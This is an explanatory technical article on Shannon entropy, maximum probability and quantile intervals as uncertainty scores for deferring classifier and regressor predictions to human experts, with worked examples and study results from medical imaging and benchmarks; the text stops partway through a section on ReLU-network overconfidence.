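# Shannon entropy and quantile regression as uncertainty measures for classifiers and regressors in safety-critical use

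## Classifiers, regressors and the inputs they find hard

An uncertainty measure gives each prediction of a machine-learning model a number that should be higher when the prediction is less trustworthy. Two common measures come from Shannon entropy and quantile regression. Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers, so it suits models that choose among categories. Quantile regression trains a model to output a range for an unknown number, and a wide range signals an uncertain prediction. Where a wrong answer can injure someone, engineers use such measures to decide which predictions a system may act on and which a person should check. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a car that slows down in dense fog because its uncertainty is high, and a diagnostic model that refers uncertain tumour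 cases to a radiologist.

### What the models output

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For photographs of skin the list might be benign mole, melanoma and other cancer. A neural network first produces one unbounded number per class, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

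Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, and this maximum probability is its stated confidence. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same result. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture contains. Softmax has no output for "none of these", so even a photograph of a shoe gets probabilities for the three classes.

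A regressor outputs a number, such as the diameter of a tumour. An ordinary regressor gives a single estimate, say 15 mm, without indicating how far off it might be. A model trained by quantile regression instead estimates quantiles, using an asymmetric penalty called the pinball loss. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of outcomes falls. If the model estimates the 5% quantile at 12 mm and the 95% quantile at 19 mm, the 90% prediction interval between them is 7 mm wide.

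### Sending some inputs to a person

A system that can hand cases to a person usually chooses them by comparing an uncertainty score u(x) for each input x with a threshold τ. It answers when u(x) ≤ τ and defers otherwise. C. K. Chow analysed deferral for character recognition in 1957, using the maximum class probability to decide. The Shannon entropy of the class probabilities can be used instead. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. For regressors, Rabanser describes the same rule with the length of the prediction interval as the score.

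The answered share is the fraction of inputs on which the system gives a prediction. Raising τ increases this share and usually the number of wrong predictions too. The right setting depends on how serious an error is compared with a referral, but no setting helps much if the model's errors are not on the inputs with high scores.

### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and confidently wrong

Some inputs are ambiguous, meaning that even a perfect model would be uncertain of the correct answer. In *Observer variability for Lung-RADS categorisation of lung cancer screening CTs*, seven readers sorted the chest scans of 160 people into risk categories, and for 94 people at least one pair of readings conflicted. Individual readers judged between 44% and 61% of the scans positive. Agreement on chest X-rays is also low. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* measured it with Krippendorff's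 alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and found 0.18 for lung nodules and 0.51 for fractures. Disagreement is only a rough sign of ambiguity, because a reader may miss something that is plain to another. Readers disagreed about fractures mainly because some of them missed subtle breaks.

Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, using about 92,000 images of skin lesions. The sources of the images had marked 3,289 lesions as indeterminate, neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant. Koole and colleagues kept these out of training and then ran five kinds of classifier on them. All five gave the indeterminate lesions higher average entropy than the ordinary test images, as a useful score should for ambiguous inputs.

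An unfamiliar input is one unlike the training data. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people on one type of MRI brain scan. They then assembled images for which its answer would mean little: brains with stroke lesions or large tumours, CT scans, and MRI scans of hearts and abdomens. Even for a heart scan, softmax divides all the probability between "Alzheimer's" and "normal".

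Unfamiliar inputs can be much less obvious than that. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained skin-lesion classifiers on pictures without rulers, pen marks or colour charts, then tested them on pictures with ink or charts. The lesions were of the usual kind, and only their surroundings had changed. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same. In semantic shift, new classes appear, like the stroke lesions above. Both are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Anthony and colleagues tried 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar images, and most did worse when the ink or chart differed in colour from the lesion. Black pen marks were harder to detect than red ones, although they look less like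 anything in the training pictures.

The most dangerous case is the confident error, a wrong prediction with a low uncertainty score. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) shows malignant skin lesions from a clinic that had contributed no training data. These lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant ones in the training set, and the classifier labelled them benign with high confidence. The terms overlap because "ambiguous" and "unfamiliar" describe an input, while "confident error" describes the model's prediction. The lesions from the new clinic were both unfamiliar and confidently misclassified.

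Classifiers can make confident errors even on images from their usual sources. Koole and colleagues grouped test images from these sources by how many of four other methods misclassified them. Average entropy rose with the number of failures but fell again for the images that all four got wrong, so a rule that defers only high-entropy cases passes many of these images. The four methods shared an architecture and training data, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. Some apparent errors may also be errors in the labels, a possibility that Bungert and colleagues raise for one of their most confident failures.

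### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Researchers usually trace uncertainty to two sources. Aleatoric (data) uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome, given the input. Epistemic (model) uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili may think *kichwa* is equally likely to mean "head" or "tail", the same odds as for the coin. Looking up the word removes that uncertainty, but further study does not make the toss predictable.

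Ambiguous inputs carry data uncertainty, and unfamiliar inputs carry mostly model uncertainty. The two need different remedies. More training data may help with unfamiliar inputs, while an ambiguous scan needs a further test or a human judgement.

However, the division between data and model uncertainty depends on the chosen model and its features. If benign and malignant lesions overlap in diameter, a model that receives only the diameter has data uncertainty about many cases. Adding a second measurement that separates the two groups removes this uncertainty, but the model then needs more data to fit, so its model uncertainty grows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore treat the terms as relative to a setting, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*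 (2024) goes further and argues that researchers use the two terms for more concepts than they can cover.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample to the common description of model uncertainty as the part that more data removes. In it, inputs come from two regions. All the training data lie in region 0, where labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals the same hidden bit, 0 or 1, about which the data from region 0 carry no information. The uncertainty in region 1 is not noise, because anyone who knew the bit could predict every label there. A million more examples from region 0 would not reduce that uncertainty, but one example from region 1 would remove it. Similarly, a hospital that keeps adding scans from its old machine may learn nothing about how its classifier will perform on scans from a new one.

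### Ranking and calibration

Calibration is one of two properties that can make an uncertainty score good. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

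The corresponding property for intervals is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside them. (Papers on deferral often use the same word for the share of inputs the model answers.) Intervals with a stated level of 90% should contain 90% of the true values. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which must hold at each input. The two can differ widely. If the intervals contain the true value for all of 90 routine patients and none of 10 unusual ones, marginal coverage is exactly 90%.

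The other property is ranking, which means that inputs the model is likely to get wrong should have higher uncertainty scores than inputs it is likely to get right. Deferral by threshold depends on ranking, and a model can rank inputs well even if it is poorly calibrated. For example, suppose a classifier is right on five inputs, each with confidence 0.98, and wrong on five others, each with confidence 0.95. It is very poorly calibrated, because its average confidence is 96.5% and its accuracy is 50%. But deferring inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold between 0.95 and 0.98 removes every error and keeps every correct answer.

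A classifier that outputs confidence 0.9 for every input and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deferral because its confidence is the same for errors and correct answers. Similarly, a regressor's intervals can have exactly 90% coverage, but if they all have the same width, they cannot be used to rank inputs by uncertainty. Shrinking intervals to a tenth of their proper width preserves their ranking, but leaves most true values outside them. Bungert and colleagues therefore treat preventing silent failures as a separate task from calibration.

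Recalibrating a model's confidences therefore need not improve deferral. Many recalibration methods pass each confidence through an increasing function fitted on held-out data. Rabanser and Papernot point out that this does not change the order of the inputs, so a system that answers a given share of them will answer the same inputs and make the same errors as before.

Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, is a partial exception. It divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax, and with three or more classes this can change how inputs rank by maximum probability. For example, logits of 2, 1 and −10 give a maximum probability of 0.73, and logits of 2, 0 and 0 give 0.79. With T = 3 these become 0.58 and 0.49, which reverses the order. In Rabanser and Papernot's image experiments, temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but hardly changed how well the classifiers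 selected which inputs to answer. Averaging five separately trained networks improved this selection more.

### Testing a score

The standard test of ranking for classifiers is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Applied to errors, it has a simple meaning: it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect separation gets 1. Five invented predictions show the calculation:

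| Input | Uncertainty score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | correct |
| B | 0.25 | wrong |
| C | 0.40 | correct |
| D | 0.70 | correct |
| E | 0.90 | wrong |

Three correct and two wrong predictions make six pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction has the lower score in four of them (A–B, A–E, C–E and D–E), so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. The other two pairs are misordered because input B is a confident error. Squaring the scores would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

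In *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2024) proved that, for two-class problems, the AUROC is highest exactly when a score ranks inputs by their true probability of misclassification. This result is useful because that probability cannot be observed for a single input, but the AUROC can be calculated from the scores and whether each prediction was correct. The highest attainable AUROC can still be below 1, since predictions on ambiguous inputs are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

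The AUROC does not measure how often the classifier errs overall. A curve of error rate against the share of inputs answered reflects both the classifier's errors and how well the score orders its predictions. With a threshold of 0.5, the system in the table answers A, B and C, which is 60% of the inputs, and gets one of the three wrong, for an error rate of 33%. Without deferral, the error rate would be 40%. A perfect ordering would put the three correct predictions first and have no errors at 60%, so the score falls well short of the best possible.

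The area under this curve, the AURC, is the error rate averaged over all answered shares, and lower is better. Answering one more input at each step gives error rates of 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, with an average of 0.30. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that this average gives confident errors too much weight. In the example, B contributes more than six times as much as E. Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the number of errors among the answered inputs by the number of all inputs before averaging. B then counts four times as much as E, because the system answers B at four steps and E at one. On five of six data sets, using the AUGRC substantially changed which scores ranked best.

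A classifier can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse, as the skin-lesion study by Koole and colleagues shows. Among six classifiers that separated malignant from non-malignant lesions, DropConnect, which randomly switches off connections in the network, had the worst ECE (0.057) but the second-best AUROC (0.885). Flipout, which draws the network's weights at random from learned distributions, had the second-best ECE (0.020) but the worst AUROC (0.842). An ensemble, which combines several networks trained for the same task, had the best AURC. Deferring the 20% of images with the highest entropy cut its error rate from 7.4% to 2.5% on the remaining images. On a test set of about 5,900 images, this removes nearly three quarters of the errors but leaves roughly 120 among the answers that no clinician would check. The test images came from the same sources as the training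 images, so these figures may not carry over to a new clinic.

A regressor's errors vary in size, so the natural question is whether wider intervals go with larger errors. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the ranking by width agrees with the ranking by error, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. Suppose four tumours have intervals 2, 4, 6 and 10 mm wide, and the central estimates are off by 1, 3, 2 and 5 mm. The width ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the error ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4. If d is the difference between a tumour's two ranks and n is the number of tumours, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Another method is to count pairs, as the AUROC does. Here the wider interval has the larger error in five of the six pairs. Pignet and colleagues use this kind of count, called a concordance index, for errors that vary continuously. Even ideal widths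 would rarely give a correlation of 1, because the true value often lies near the middle of a wide interval, where the error is small.

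## Shannon entropy of a predicted class distribution

### Definition, units and range

Shannon entropy condenses a classifier's full list of class probabilities into one number. For probabilities p₁, …, p_K over K classes it is

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

where 0 log 0 counts as 0. The quantity −log p is the surprise of an event with probability p. It is zero for a certain event and grows as the event becomes less likely. Entropy is therefore the average surprise of learning the true class, provided that the probabilities are correct.

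Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats, with 1 nat equal to 1.44 bits. The base changes the unit but not how inputs rank by entropy. The softmax probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier example contribute 0.39, 0.50 and 0.31 bits, so their entropy is 1.20 bits, or 0.83 nats.

Entropy ranges from 0, when one class has probability 1, to log K, when all K classes are equally likely. In bits, the maximum is 1 for two classes, 1.58 for three and 9.97 for a thousand. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives an effective number of classes. For example, an entropy of 2 bits equals that of four equally likely classes.

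Dividing the entropy by log K gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1, which is 0.76 for the softmax example. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) requires any uncertainty score for unordered classes to be non-negative and to reach zero and its maximum for the same predictions as entropy. Several other scores meet these conditions, including a rescaled version of the maximum probability.

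Normalising entropy does not make thresholds transferable between classifiers. A prediction split evenly between two classes, with zero probability on any others, is equally uncertain however many classes there are, but its normalised entropy is 1 with two classes, 0.63 with three and 0.10 with a thousand. Within a single classifier, the number of classes K is fixed, so normalising does not change the ranking of inputs.

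### From a known source to a model's estimate

Shannon entropy comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which is about reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Chen, Wiggins and Andreou (2024), in *Taming Uncertainty in a Complex World*, derive it by counting binary digits. Suppose there are eight equally likely messages, so that identifying one takes three digits, and divide them into groups of four, two and two. Someone who knows the group still needs two digits to identify a message in the first group and one digit in either of the others, an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.5 digits. Knowing the group therefore saves an average of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 digits, which is the entropy of the group probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

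In that setting the probabilities are facts about the source of the messages. A classifier's probabilities are estimates, and their entropy is a property of the estimate. If the true probabilities are q and the model predicts p, the average surprise is the cross-entropy:

−Σ qₖ log pₖ = H(q) + Σ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ)

The last term is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy on labelled examples, which pushes p towards q but does not guarantee that they match.

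Chen and colleagues give an example from football. A team has a 10% chance of winning, 10% of drawing and 80% of losing, but an ill-informed bettor puts the chances at 80%, 10% and 10%. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.92 bits. The relative entropy is 2.1 bits, so the bettor's average surprise is 3.02 bits, and the win that the bettor expects happens only one time in ten. The maximum probability doesn't reveal the error either, since it is 0.8 in both cases. No score that depends only on the predicted probabilities can reveal this kind of error, so miscalibration affects entropy and other such scores alike. The next comparisons assume correct probabilities to isolate the effect of the formula.

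### Maximum probability and margin

Two simpler scores are alternatives to entropy. One is the model's estimate of its chance of being wrong, 1 − m, where m is the maximum probability. The other is the margin score, 1 minus the gap between the largest and second-largest probabilities. Entropy depends on all K probabilities, the margin score on the largest two, and 1 − m on only the largest.

With two classes the smaller probability is 1 − m, so m determines everything:

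| Maximum probability m | 1 − m | Margin score | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

All three scores fall as m rises, so they rank inputs identically. For example, deferring every input with more than 0.47 bits of entropy is the same as deferring every input with a maximum probability below 0.9. The skin-lesion classifiers of Koole and colleagues had only two classes, so deferring the same share of images by maximum probability should have given the same results as deferring by entropy.

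With more classes, the scores can disagree. The next table shows three predictions from a classifier with eleven classes. If the probabilities are correct, the chance of error is 1 − m.

| Prediction | Chance of error | Margin score | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two classes at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: one class at 0.6, ten at 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 2.30 |
| C: five classes at 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 2.32 |

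B has more than twice the entropy of A but is less likely to be wrong. B and C have almost the same entropy, although C is twice as likely to be wrong. The margin score ranks A and B correctly but gives A and C the same value.

### How closely entropy tracks the chance of error

Two classical inequalities limit how far entropy and the chance of error can diverge. Let e = 1 − m be the chance of error, and let h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) be the entropy of a two-way split into e and 1 − e. Fano's inequality is

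H(p) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

The proof in *Quantum information theory* identifies the true class in two steps. The first step, learning whether the top class is correct, carries h(e) bits. The second is needed only if the top class is wrong, which has probability e, and identifying the true class among the other K − 1 then adds at most log₂(K − 1) bits. The two sides of the inequality are equal when the other classes are equally likely, as they are in B: h(0.4) + 0.4 × log₂ 10 = 0.97 + 1.33 = 2.30 bits. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) writes the right-hand side as the largest entropy possible for a given error probability. Information theorists mostly use the inequality to prove that no code can beat a channel's limits, and *Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime* (2026) describes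 it as their most common tool for such proofs.

The Hellman–Raviv bound works in the other direction:

e ≤ H(p)/2, with H in bits

*Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) credits the bound H ≥ 2e to several groups besides Hellman and Raviv. For a single prediction with e at most 0.5, the two-step argument gives H ≥ h(e), and h(e) is at least 2e. When e is larger, every class has a surprise of at least −log₂(1 − e) bits, which is more than 2e. Prediction A meets the bound exactly, with an error probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit.

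If the probabilities are correct, low entropy guarantees a low probability of error. A prediction with 0.1 bits of entropy has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Moderate entropy is much less informative. With eleven classes, an entropy of 1 bit is compatible with any error probability from 13% to 50%, and with a thousand classes the range starts at about 7%. With two classes, entropy determines the error probability exactly, because log₂(K − 1) is zero and Fano's inequality becomes an equality. Entropy and maximum probability can therefore disagree more in classifiers with many classes.

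### Chow's rule for deferral

Chow's 1970 analysis of deferral shows which of the two scores a system should use under simple costs. It rests on four premises:

- Every wrong answer costs 1, and every right answer costs 0.
- Deferring an input costs a fixed amount c.
- The predicted probabilities are the true ones.
- The aim is the lowest average cost.

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and deferring has a loss of c, then answering with class k has an expected loss of 1 − pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of class k. The most probable class, with probability m, has the lowest expected loss, 1 − m. The system should therefore defer whenever 1 − m is greater than c, whatever the other probabilities are.

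*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes with c = 0.2. The system answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and defers in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so the estimates can be inaccurate as long as each one falls on the correct side of both thresholds.

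In the eleven-class example with c = 0.45, Chow's rule defers A, whose expected error cost is 0.5, and answers B, whose expected error cost is 0.4. The total expected cost is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. An entropy threshold cannot produce these decisions because B has the higher entropy. A system that thresholds entropy can only answer both inputs (expected cost 0.90), defer both (0.90), or answer A and defer B (0.95).

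When staff can check only a fixed number of cases, referring the inputs with the lowest maximum probability leaves the fewest expected errors among the rest, provided that the probabilities are correct and all errors are equally serious. If missing a melanoma is worse than a false alarm, the referral rule has to weight each kind of error separately.

The third premise is the hardest to satisfy. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that the true class probabilities are difficult to estimate, especially with deep neural networks. In practice, engineers use the model's estimates instead, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) says the resulting maximum-probability score is probably the most frequently used. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule performed poorly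 when the estimates contained large errors, and they proposed separate thresholds for different classes. When the estimates are wrong, Chow's argument no longer guarantees that maximum probability beats entropy, so only a test can show which ranks a given model's errors better.

### When the spread over alternatives matters

Entropy is the right score under a different loss, the log loss. A system that reports all its probabilities has a log loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the true class. A's loss is 1 bit whichever of its two classes is true. B's loss is 0.74 bits with probability 0.6 and 4.64 bits with probability 0.4, an average of 2.30 bits. The average loss equals the entropy in both cases, so B is the worse prediction under log loss.

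*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) derives the best deferral rule for log loss, which is to defer when the relative entropy between the true and predicted probabilities is at least c − H(q), where q is the true probabilities. If the model is correct, the relative entropy is zero and the rule becomes a threshold on entropy. Otherwise, the rule also depends on the relative entropy, which cannot be calculated from the prediction alone.

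Log loss is a reasonable penalty when someone uses the whole list of probabilities rather than just the top class. Examples are a doctor who plans further tests from a list of possible diagnoses and a program that takes a classifier's probabilities as input. If each test could split the remaining diagnoses in any way the doctor liked, finding the right diagnosis would take one yes-or-no test for distribution A. For B it would take 2.36 on average, because the doctor would need one test to check the leading diagnosis and, in the 40% of cases where it is wrong, an average of 3.4 more to separate the other ten. Entropy in bits is a lower limit on the average number of tests, and for B it is 2.30.

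This argument supports using entropy to measure how much work a case will take to resolve, but it is weaker support for using entropy to choose which cases to refer. Case B is more work for the doctor, but the classifier is more likely to be right about it without help, so a clinic that mainly wants to avoid wrong answers should still refer case A first.

Entropy is also useful for ensembles because the entropy of their averaged prediction separates into a part due to the data and a part due to the model. Bilson and colleagues point out that maximum probability has the advantage of applying to a particular class. A report can give "melanoma, probability 0.7", while an entropy of 1.2 bits is not attached to any class.

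### Ordered classes

Entropy takes no account of the order of classes such as disease grades, cancer stages and credit ratings, or of some errors being worse than others. Suppose a classifier grades a disease from 1 (mildest) to 5 (most severe). It splits one patient's probability evenly between grades 1 and 2, and another's evenly between grades 1 and 5. Both predictions have an entropy of 1 bit, a maximum probability of 0.5 and a margin score of 1, because these scores depend only on the probability values and not on which classes they belong to.

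Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification in ordinal classification*, illustrate the problem with two five-class distributions that have the same entropy, 1.32, but variances of 1.62 and 3.25 when the classes are numbered from 1 to 5. For the two patients above, the variances are 0.25 and 4. Haas and Hüllermeier argue that uncertainty over ordered classes should be greatest when the probability is split evenly between the two ends of the scale. Entropy is instead greatest when all classes are equally likely.

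Variance assumes that neighbouring classes are equally far apart, which is doubtful for many medical scales. Bilson and colleagues note that the difference in severity between cancer stages I and II is not the same as between stages III and IV. Haas and Hüllermeier propose an alternative that needs no distances. It cuts the scale at each point between neighbouring classes, calculates the entropy of each resulting two-way split, and adds up the results. For the patient split between grades 1 and 2, only the cut between those grades divides the probability, so the total is 1 bit. For the patient split between grades 1 and 5, all four cuts divide it evenly, so the total is 4 bits. Equal probabilities for all five grades give 3.39 bits.

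Haas and Hüllermeier tested fourteen scores on 23 datasets with ordered classes, using gradient-boosted decision trees as the classifier. They deferred the most uncertain inputs first and measured how quickly this removed the errors. They scored this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect deferral order and 0 for a random one. When every error counted equally, they found no significant difference between the scores, except that one, which only detects predictions with several peaks, did much worse. When larger errors counted more, the scores that account for class order were significantly better than entropy, maximum probability and margin.

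On the Auto MPG dataset, which has ten classes, variance was better than entropy for squared error (0.50 against 0.34). On the CMC dataset, which has three, variance was again better for squared error (0.14 against 0.03) but worse for the plain error rate (0.24 against 0.31). The choice of score therefore depends on whether a near miss is acceptable. The finding of no difference in plain error rate is somewhat uncertain, because many of the datasets contain only a few hundred cases and the results varied widely between test splits.

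### Measured differences between the scores

Chow's argument supports using maximum probability to avoid errors, but experimental results are less consistent. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared entropy with 1 − m and with the Brier measure, 1 − Σpₖ², in *probly*, a software package with its own benchmark. The Brier measure depends on all the probabilities, as entropy does, but gives small ones less weight. In the eleven-class example it is 0.50 for A and 0.62 for B, so it also ranks B as more uncertain.

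Hofman and colleagues compared methods that produce several sets of class probabilities for each image and average them. They trained each method three times and varied only which of three formulas they applied to its output. They judged the results by the AURC, the error rate on answered images averaged over all possible shares of images answered. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the choice of formula hardly mattered. The AURC with entropy and with maximum probability differed by at most 0.11 percentage points across nine methods, and for a deep ensemble of ten networks it was 0.30% with all three formulas.

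The differences were larger on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The table gives the AURC in per cent.

| Method | Entropy | Maximum probability | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 6.55 | 6.76 | 6.49 |
| Bayesian neural network | 7.02 | 8.00 | 7.05 |
| Dropout | 7.95 | 8.50 | 7.93 |
| DropConnect | 8.08 | 8.54 | 8.06 |
| Laplace approximation | 8.43 | 7.77 | 7.89 |
| BatchEnsemble | 8.79 | 8.87 | 8.83 |
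| SubEnsemble | 9.80 | 7.52 | 7.71 |
| SNGP | 10.80 | 10.39 | 10.50 |

Hofman and colleagues describe the three measures as nearly interchangeable for this task on both datasets, which understates some of the ImageNet differences. The SubEnsemble, in which ten output layers share one network, ranks second-best in the table with maximum probability but second-worst with entropy. Its results barely changed between training runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

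Entropy did better than maximum probability for five of the eight methods. If the averaged probabilities had been correct, maximum probability should have done better for all eight, apart from sampling noise. The probabilities were presumably wrong in different ways for different methods, so neither score is a safe default for a classifier with many classes. The Brier measure was never the worst of the three on ImageNet, so it is a reasonable compromise when there is no labelled data to compare them on.

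The same study found a clear advantage for entropy in detecting unfamiliar images, but for that test it used a different quantity, the disagreement among a method's several predictions. With the deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and images from CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar inputs, the entropy-based measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 90.1%, against 79.9% for the measure based on maximum probability. The measure based on maximum probability is exactly zero whenever all members of the ensemble choose the same class, which they usually do. Because the test compared measures of disagreement, it does not show that the entropy of a single prediction detects unfamiliar inputs better than its maximum probability.

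In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compared the scores on 14 tabular datasets with two kinds of classifier, naive Bayes and generative forests. They measured accuracy on the answered inputs, averaged over all rates of deferral. On the ten datasets with two classes, entropy, maximum probability and margin gave identical results to four decimal places, as expected. On the other four, entropy and maximum probability differed by at most 0.007, and neither was consistently better.

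The larger differences were between these scores and robustness measures. A robustness measure is how much someone could alter the model before its predicted class changed. One version depends on the gap in joint probability (the probability of a class and the input's features together) between the two most probable classes. For example, a model might give two patients the same 90% probability of disease but assign the second patient's combination of features a probability a hundred times lower. Entropy is the same for both patients, but the gap in joint probability is a hundred times smaller for the second, so that prediction counts as much less robust.

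A second version alters the model's internal parameters instead, and it performed better. It had the highest score of all eight measures on 6 of the 14 datasets with naive Bayes and on 7 with generative forests. When Detavernier and De Bock trained naive Bayes on only 50 cases and corrupted a fifth of the feature values, it scored highest on 9 datasets. On a dataset of students' mathematics results, the generative forest scored 0.777 with entropy and 0.962 with the parameter-based measure. But on a dataset of heart scans, naive Bayes scored 0.946 with entropy and 0.892 with the parameter-based measure.

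These datasets are small, with at most 3,000 cases each, and the robustness measures need a model of how probable the features are, which an ordinary neural-network classifier doesn't have. Detavernier and De Bock also combined the two approaches by taking a weighted average of each input's position in the two rankings. With naive Bayes, combining an entropy score averaged over ten models with the joint-probability measure gave a better result than either alone on 8 of the 14 datasets.

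## Low entropy on wrong answers

Entropy is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it, and a neural network's probabilities depend heavily on how large its logits are. A single network can therefore give a wrong answer with almost zero entropy.

### The size of the logits

Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, with an entropy of 0.53 bits. Multiplying both logits by five keeps the predicted class the same but changes the probabilities to 0.99995 and 0.00005, which lowers the entropy to about 0.0007 bits. A system that defers above 0.3 bits would defer the first prediction and act on the second, even if both are wrong.

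Training tends to enlarge the gap between logits. The cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified example is 0.18 bits when the gap is 2 and 0.00007 bits when it is 10. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger gaps always lower the training loss. On new data the network makes some errors, and the loss on each one is 3.07 bits with a gap of 2 but 14.4 bits with a gap of 10. If the network is right 88% of the time, its average loss is 0.53 bits with the smaller gap and 1.73 bits with the larger. The training loss doesn't reflect this increase, because the network no longer makes errors on the training data.

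### Overconfidence in trained networks

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were much more confident than they were accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, while an older five-layer design had 4.9%. ECE grew with depth, width and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused the overconfidence. Late in one training run, the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities became less realistic even as its accuracy improved.

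Training labels also contribute to low entropy on wrong answers, because each label gives one class a probability of 100%, even if the picture is distorted or shows several objects. In *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, to estimate how hard each training image was. They then added a loss term that rewards high entropy, with more weight on harder images. On ImageNet, this lowered one network's ECE by 3.7 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 0.55 points.

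Later work suggests that memorising training data may not fully explain why large networks are overconfident. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites a proof by Bai and colleagues that even logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, is overconfident when it has few parameters and plenty of data. Lane also cites *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) for the finding that newer networks are often better calibrated. In that study, a network's structure affected calibration more than its size did, and some of the best-calibrated models were recent ones without convolutions, the layers that apply the same small filters across a whole image.

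### Inputs far from the training data

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. These networks become overconfident far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for almost any input x, multiplying x by a growing number α drives the probability of one class towards 1, and therefore the entropy towards zero.

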